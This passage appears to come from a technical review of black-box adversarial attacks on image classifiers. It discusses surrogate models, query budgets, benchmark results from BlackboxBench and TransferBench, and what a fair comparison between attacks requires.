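With 1,000 images, the margin of error of a success rate is at most about 3 percentage points, so most of this stability is to be expected. The average query count can vary more: if each image takes between 0 and 10,000 queries, the standard deviation of the average could be as high as 158. The test supports using 1,000 images, but not 50 or 100, to compare attacks that differ by many points. All five subsets came from the same collection, so the test does not show how the attacks would do on other kinds of photographs.

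Results for single images varied widely, even within one class. Some images resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries. Zheng and colleagues drew slices around easy and hard images and found that the hard ones lay far from any decision boundary, while the easy ones were close to several.

The flat-boundary calculation for ℓ2 attacks gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the boundary is at distance *r* and the starting direction is no help, a perfect search of *k* directions out of *d* reaches a distance of *r*√(*d*/*k*). Getting within ε therefore takes

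$$k \approx d\,\frac{r^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

directions. At ε = 5 on a 224 × 224 image, that is about 1,500 directions for *r* = 0.5 and about 6,000 for *r* = 1. An image twice as far from the boundary takes about four times as many.

A few hard images can dominate an average query count. A white-box attack would measure hardness better than slices do, because it estimates *r* for each image. An evaluator could then report fooling rates separately for images with small and large *r*, which would show whether two attacks differ in effectiveness or were only tested on different samples.

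### How surrogate models change the test

Unlike RayS, CISA has the advantage of a surrogate model whose gradients the attacker can compute. According to Zheng and colleagues, it first attacks the surrogate to produce a promising altered image, then refines this image by querying the target. During refinement, it samples new changes according to how sensitive each part of the image is to noise. The surrogate's gradients guide these updates, and the answers to earlier queries set the step size and the spread of the samples.

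CISA's lead over RayS therefore reflects both its surrogate model and its search method. Starting RayS or QEBA from the same transferred image could separate the two effects, but BlackboxBench doesn't include this test. Its table of attack settings also omits CISA, so the table doesn't show how closely the surrogate resembled the target.

How much a surrogate is worth can be estimated from the earlier formula for label probes. Suppose its gradient has a cosine of α with the normal to the target's boundary. Random probes would need

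$$B \approx \frac{\pi d\,\alpha^2}{2}$$

queries to reach the same cosine. For α = 0.1 and a 224 × 224 image, that is about 2,400. A surrogate that points almost 85° away from the right direction would still be worth more than twice a budget of 1,000 queries.

It may even succeed at once. Rossi's white-box attack on ResNet-18 needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.45. If the boundary were flat at that distance, moving along a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the boundary's normal would cross it at 4.5, inside the common bound of 5. Crossing it within BlackboxBench's bound of 3 would require a cosine of at least 0.15.

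Label probes can improve the surrogate's direction only slowly. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the best combination has a cosine of about √(α² + β²), where α is the surrogate's cosine and β is the cosine from the probes alone. With α = 0.1 and 100 probes (β = 0.02), the combined cosine is about 0.102, compared with 0.1 for the surrogate alone.

Several small-budget attacks use this kind of help. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) introduced SQBA, which uses a surrogate to guide a label-only search. Xu and colleagues made surrogate versions of their ray search, ARS-OPT, which add the surrogate's suggestion to the random turns that the attack compares. They tested these versions only at 2,000 queries or more, so there is no evidence from them about budgets of a few hundred, where the calculation suggests that a surrogate would matter most.

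### What a surrogate achieves without queries

The attacker can also skip the search and send the transferred image directly. The table gives success rates in per cent for this approach, taken from one set of results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM takes repeated gradient steps on the surrogate. DI2-FGSM also resizes and pads the image at random between steps. Bayesian Attack, which is unrelated to Bayes Attack, uses many variants of the surrogate.

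| Transfer attack | VGG-19 | WRN-28-10 | DenseNet-121 | PyramidNet | WRN-28-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.2 | 29.9 | 23.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| DI2-FGSM | 39.9 | 60.1 | 49.2 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Bayesian Attack | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 5.1 |

The leaderboard does not give a norm, bound or goal for these results, so they cannot serve as a baseline for any particular label-only attack. They still show how much the outcome depends on the method and the target. On VGG-19, a better way of using the same kind of surrogate raises the rate from 14.2% to 87.6%, but none of the methods helps on the adversarially trained network.

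In another set of results, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, every attack succeeded on 32% to 34% of images against that network. When weak and strong attacks succeed at nearly the same rate, most of the successes are on images that the network would misclassify after almost any change of that size.

The leaderboard's averages also need correcting, because they include the surrogate itself, on which the attacks nearly always succeed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM averages 28.8% over all nine networks but 19.9% over the other eight.

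The same applies to the best transfer result that Zheng and colleagues report for ImageNet. It combines the SIA attack, which transforms each part of the image differently, with an ensemble of five surrogates. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, it succeeded on an average of 78.5% of images across the benchmark's 17 targets, which include the five surrogates. If it succeeded on every image against those five, its average over the other 12 networks was about 70%. This is still very high for an attack that uses no information from the target, and nearly twice DPAttack's rate on ResNet-50 after ten queries under a looser bound.

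A surrogate that works well against one target may be useless against another. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 surrogate-target pairs drawn from 12 ImageNet networks. Attacks usually transferred well between sizes of the same architecture, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Transfer between architectures was irregular. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer, although the two process images differently. Training mattered more than architecture, and attacks transferred poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

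*RobustBlack* (2024) gives a similar result for BASES, an attack that adjusts the weights of several surrogates using the target's scores. Its success rate against the most robust ImageNet models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used recent robust networks as surrogates. A newly published defence can therefore help an attacker against existing ones. *RobustBlack* criticises BlackboxBench for leaving out interactions between recent defences and attacks.

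The bound also affects which surrogate method works best. Transfer attacks designed to add features of another class to the image do very well at loose bounds but poorly at tight ones. In one example, Zheng and colleagues attacked a photograph of a dam. With a change of at most 0.01, an ordinary transfer attack changed the label to "groyne", a similar structure, while the feature-based attacks failed. At larger bounds, one of the feature-based attacks changed the label to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble".

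### Does feedback still help once there is a surrogate?

TransferBench, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark, tests attacks that build an image on an ensemble of surrogates and then refine it with queries to the target. Across its 17 settings, the queries added little. This seems to conflict with BlackboxBench, where the leading label-only attack combines a surrogate with queries.

The two benchmarks make different comparisons.

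| | No feedback from the target | Feedback from the target |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | Fixed or random patterns | RayS, QEBA, Triangle Attack |
| Surrogate | Pure transfer attacks | CISA, SQBA, BASES |

CISA's lead over RayS, a difference within the right-hand column, shows that a surrogate helps an attacker who already has feedback. In the TransferBench result, which concerns the bottom row, an attacker who already has surrogates gains little from feedback. The two results are compatible if most of the attack's success comes from the surrogate, which the calculation with 100 label probes also suggests.

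The attacks also differ in the feedback they receive and in what they try to do. BASES uses confidence scores to reweight its surrogates, whereas CISA receives only labels and keeps shrinking the change to the image after its first success. Shrinking doesn't help if the transferred image already meets a loose bound, but it could determine whether the attack succeeds under an ℓ2 bound of 3. Queries may also help more when the surrogates are poor, since there is more left to gain. In the *RobustBlack* figures, though, BASES could not make up for unsuitable surrogates even with scores.

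To run the missing experiment, an evaluator would only need to count how often CISA's transferred starting image already fools the target within the bound, then count again after 100, 250 and 1,000 queries. The increase would measure how much the target's labels contribute.

### What must be equal in a fair comparison

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sort them by what the attacker knows and can do. They ask whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what each query returns, and what amount and quality of outside data the attacker has. They treat access to ready-made models as a related question, because anyone can download such models without having the data.

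Several comparisons in this field fail on one of these points.

| Condition | What has to match | A comparison where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Labels, some scores or all scores | LSDAT (labels) and Square Attack (scores) |
| Outside data | The number of images and their similarity to the victims | GuidedRay with 30 reference images and HopSkipJump with one |
| Surrogates | The number of models and their similarity to the target | CISA and RayS in BlackboxBench |
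| Query access | The cap, and any queries used on earlier images | RLGPA with a network trained on earlier images and SparseEvo |

A comparison that gives only one attack an extra resource can still be useful to someone who has that resource, but it cannot show that one search method is better than another. Suya and colleagues repeated a published comparison in which a new attack had surrogates and an older one did not. When they gave the older attack surrogates too, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

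More feedback does not guarantee a higher success rate. Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes, a setting researchers have studied much less than the others. Suya and colleagues adapted full-score attacks to this setting and obtained its best results so far, but these still fell short of label-only attacks. An attacker who sees a few scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the best possible partial-score attack is at least as good. Partial-score attacks measure worse because less work has gone into them.

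Evaluators should include stronger baselines from more restricted settings. A new score-based attack with a small query budget should have to beat the best label-only attack, and a new attack that uses surrogate models should have to beat pure transfer from the same models.

Suya and colleagues also argue for counting the attacker's own computing time. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but in Suya and colleagues' tests, some achieved notably higher success rates when each attack had the same amount of time instead. The argument also applies to label-only attacks. Duwe and colleagues complain that some of these run slowly, and Bayes Attack refits its statistical model after every failed guess. Doubling the number of guesses makes an exact fit of that model take about eight times as long, so an attack that uses very few queries may still take longer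 than one that uses ten times as many.
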